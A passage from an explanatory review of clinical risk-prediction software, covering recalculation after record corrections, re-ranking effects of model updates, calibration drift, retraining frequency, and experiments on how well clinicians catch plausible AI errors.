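However, abstention can do harm. People who rarely see a doctor have the most gaps in their records, so they would get the fewest scores, and a busy clinician may mistake a missing score for a low risk. A withheld score should therefore lead to a question, a test or an appointment. For drug safety alerts, the cautious choice is to warn instead of abstain. If it is unclear whether a patient still takes a blood thinner, the software should warn the doctor that its check is incomplete.

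### Recalculating after a correction

When staff correct an entry, the software should find every current score that used it, recalculate each one, and alert a clinician if a decision changes. It can do this only if it stored the inputs and formula version with each score. Without them, nobody can tell how much the correction changed, which was a problem in the QRISK2 review.

Holt and colleagues planned for both corrections to patients' records and the passage of time. Their alerts used the latest data whenever a doctor opened a patient's notes, and a search of the whole practice's records every eight weeks covered patients who did not come in.

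Recalculation can also affect patients whose own data have not changed. If a hospital reviews the 100 patients with the highest scores, each patient who moves onto the list pushes another off. Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026) studied this effect on a large scale in *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* They simulated an update to a model that predicts, three hours after arrival, which emergency patients a hospital will admit. The update added laboratory results, which 83% of patients had by then. For comparison, they retrained the model without the new data.

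| Admitted patients on a list of the top 20% | Retrained without laboratory results | Updated with laboratory results | Updated, with separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those without laboratory results | 18.8% | 4.2% | 18.7% |
| All | 35.9% | 38.4% | 38.1% |

The update found more of the admitted patients overall but missed almost all of those whom nobody had tested yet, flagging about 38 of 889 in a typical test set, compared with 167 after ordinary retraining. This was mainly because the model had learned that untested patients tend to be less ill. That is true on average, and the update even estimated their risk more accurately than before. But an early warning may be most useful for a seriously ill patient whom nobody has tested.

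Separate thresholds solved most of the problem. Siddappa and colleagues reserved the same share of the list for untested patients as those patients had after ordinary retraining, and filled it with the highest-scoring untested patients. At a second hospital, the update cut the share of untested admitted patients on the list from 22.6% to 4.9%, and separate thresholds brought it back to 22.4%. They helped less for untested Black patients at the first hospital, where the share on the list fell from 14.2% to 3.9% and recovered only to 11.7%.

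These were simulations, so the figures measure missed alerts, not injuries. Admission is partly a doctor's choice, and test orders may reflect what doctors already expect, as with the sepsis model. The effect was smaller when the model predicted intensive care or death, outcomes that depend less on a doctor's choice.

### When the model itself is out of date

A score can be wrong because a patient's data are outdated or because the model no longer fits current patients, treatments or coding. For example, if heart attacks have become half as common since developers built a formula, it will overestimate everyone's risk, even when their records are correct. Updating a patient's record reveals errors caused by outdated data, but to detect an outdated model, a hospital has to compare the model's predictions with what happened to many patients.

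That comparison needs more than the AUROC, which measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk. It also needs calibration, which measures whether the predicted probabilities are right. In a well-calibrated model, about 10 in 100 patients with a predicted risk of 10% have the event. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four clinical AI systems at a large Russian healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months while the models stayed unchanged. One predicted which ward patients would soon need intensive care. In its first six months, its AUROC barely moved, from 0.82 to 0.81, but its calibration slope fell from 1.01 to 0.88, and later to 0.71. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower one means that the model exaggerates the differences in risk between patients.

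The loss of calibration was more closely associated with missing and late inputs than with changes in the patients. This makes old data harder to distinguish from an old model, because a delayed laboratory feed gives hundreds of patients outdated inputs at once. The finding is also useful for monitoring, because a hospital can count missing and late inputs every day, whereas confirmed diagnoses for one of the systems took two to eight weeks to arrive. The study covered only four systems, all from one organisation, so it can't show that the missing data caused the decline.

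#### Recalibration and retraining

Recalibration adjusts a model's probabilities without rebuilding it:

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

Changing *a* raises or lowers every patient's predicted risk, and changing *b* widens or narrows the differences between patients. If only 5% of patients with a predicted risk of 10% have the event, setting *a* to about −0.75 and leaving *b* at 1 corrects their predicted risk to 5%. The same settings lower a predicted risk of 20% to 10.6%. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model*, a study of children with Kawasaki disease, changed only *a* because the complication its model predicted occurred in 2.4% of patients in one Chinese group and 9.7% in the other.

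If *b* is positive, recalibration doesn't change the order in which a model ranks patients, so it can't fix a model that has begun to rank them badly. Kopanitsa's imaging system developed this problem, and its AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.79. *Emerging technologies for early risk stratification and precision management* recommends adjusting *a* and *b* first, then partly or fully retraining the model if its performance crosses limits set in advance.

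How often to retrain depends on how fast conditions change. In *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) replayed 409,307 visits to a children's hospital in Perth, Australia. Their model predicted how many beds the hospital would need each day. The hospital admitted about 38 children a day on average. Without retraining, the model's average daily error grew from 2.7 beds in 2019 to 10.6 in 2024. With weekly retraining, the 2024 error was about 1.8. Over the five years, monthly retraining did about as well as weekly (2.7 against 2.6 beds). A model retrained every three years had the same average AUROC as the weekly one but more than twice the bed error, so a hospital that monitored only the AUROC would have missed the larger error.

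The pandemic fell within those years, so other hospitals may see slower change. Monthly retraining would also make little sense for a model that predicts ten-year heart risk, because the outcomes take years to appear. Before any retraining, staff should check that the data feed works, or the new model will learn from faulty data. They can then run the new version in what *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* calls a silent trial, where it makes predictions on live data but clinicians don't see them. The trial is also a good time to check which patients would drop off the list.

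### Do clinicians notice when the software is wrong?

Most of these safeguards end with a person reviewing the case, and Article 22 of the GDPR gives hospitals a legal reason to involve one. Experiments show that clinicians often catch dangerous advice but are much worse at catching plausible mistakes.

The most encouraging results come from a simulated intensive care ward in London. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), 38 physicians each treated six patients, represented by a mannequin, with advice from a fictitious AI. For two of the six, the AI recommended something unsafe, such as an extreme dose of a drug that raises blood pressure. The physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or 92% counting cases where they asked for a senior opinion, but they also stopped 29% of the safe ones.

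The physicians had no time pressure and had chosen their own dose before they saw the advice, which probably helped. Eye-tracking data from 19 of them showed that they looked longer at the AI's screen when its advice was unsafe, but did not look longer at the patient's chart or monitor. They recognised a bad dose without searching for the cause. A wrong entry that leads to a believable dose could easily escape this kind of review.

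The results can be much worse when the wrong answer looks plausible. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

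Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether physicians would notice a false patient label if they could see the results of their treatment. Each of 105 physicians saw 60 fictitious patients, half of whom an AI had labelled highly sensitive to a new drug and half less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, since in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians still treated 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of those labelled less sensitive. That difference means about ten fewer patients treated and five fewer recoveries for every 30 patients labelled less sensitive.

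In a second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, since 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians rated its effectiveness at 68 out of 100 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 47 for the others, although the correct rating was zero for both. The disease was invented and the label was the only information about each patient, so trusting it was not unreasonable at first. But seeing 60 outcomes did worryingly little to change their minds.

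#### Evidence that makes errors convincing

A clinical AI can show the sources behind its answers, but it can still mislead doctors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered questions alone and then with a language model that cited its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The model helped them correct 110 wrong answers but also led them to abandon 23 right ones.

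The harm depended on whether the citations seemed to support the model. When a physician was right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support the model, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. These numbers are small, but the difference is large. The experiment used medical literature, but a false entry in a health record could have the same effect, because a summary that lists diabetes and links to a false diabetes code looks well supported.

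Explanations don't reliably help either. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which advice from a biased AI made clinicians less accurate, and images explaining the advice did not remove the effect.

#### How far to rely on human review

The case for human review is that people can do things the software can't. A nurse can ask the woman whether she still smokes, and a doctor can see that a patient looks far too well for the score. Review also removes many errors from drafts. *For the record*, a review of speech technology in health care, reports that having people check notes made by speech recognition cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. The physicians in the dermatology experiment also gained far more from the software than they lost.

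The case against relying on doctors' review is that reviewers most often miss errors that look reasonable, as most wrong or outdated entries do. Omissions are especially hard to spot. Review also takes time. *For the record* reports an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft note in simulations, which would come to more than two hours for 30 consultations. A hospital therefore probably can't count on doctors to find every error.

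None of these experiments measured how often clinicians found a false entry planted in a realistic record, so their error rates can't be applied directly to health records. They do suggest that clinicians should form their own view before they see the score, and that the software should ask them specific questions about a few cases instead of asking them to approve everything. For example, a nurse can settle this question in half a minute: "Her record says she smoked in 2019, and the decision depends on it. Does she still smoke?"
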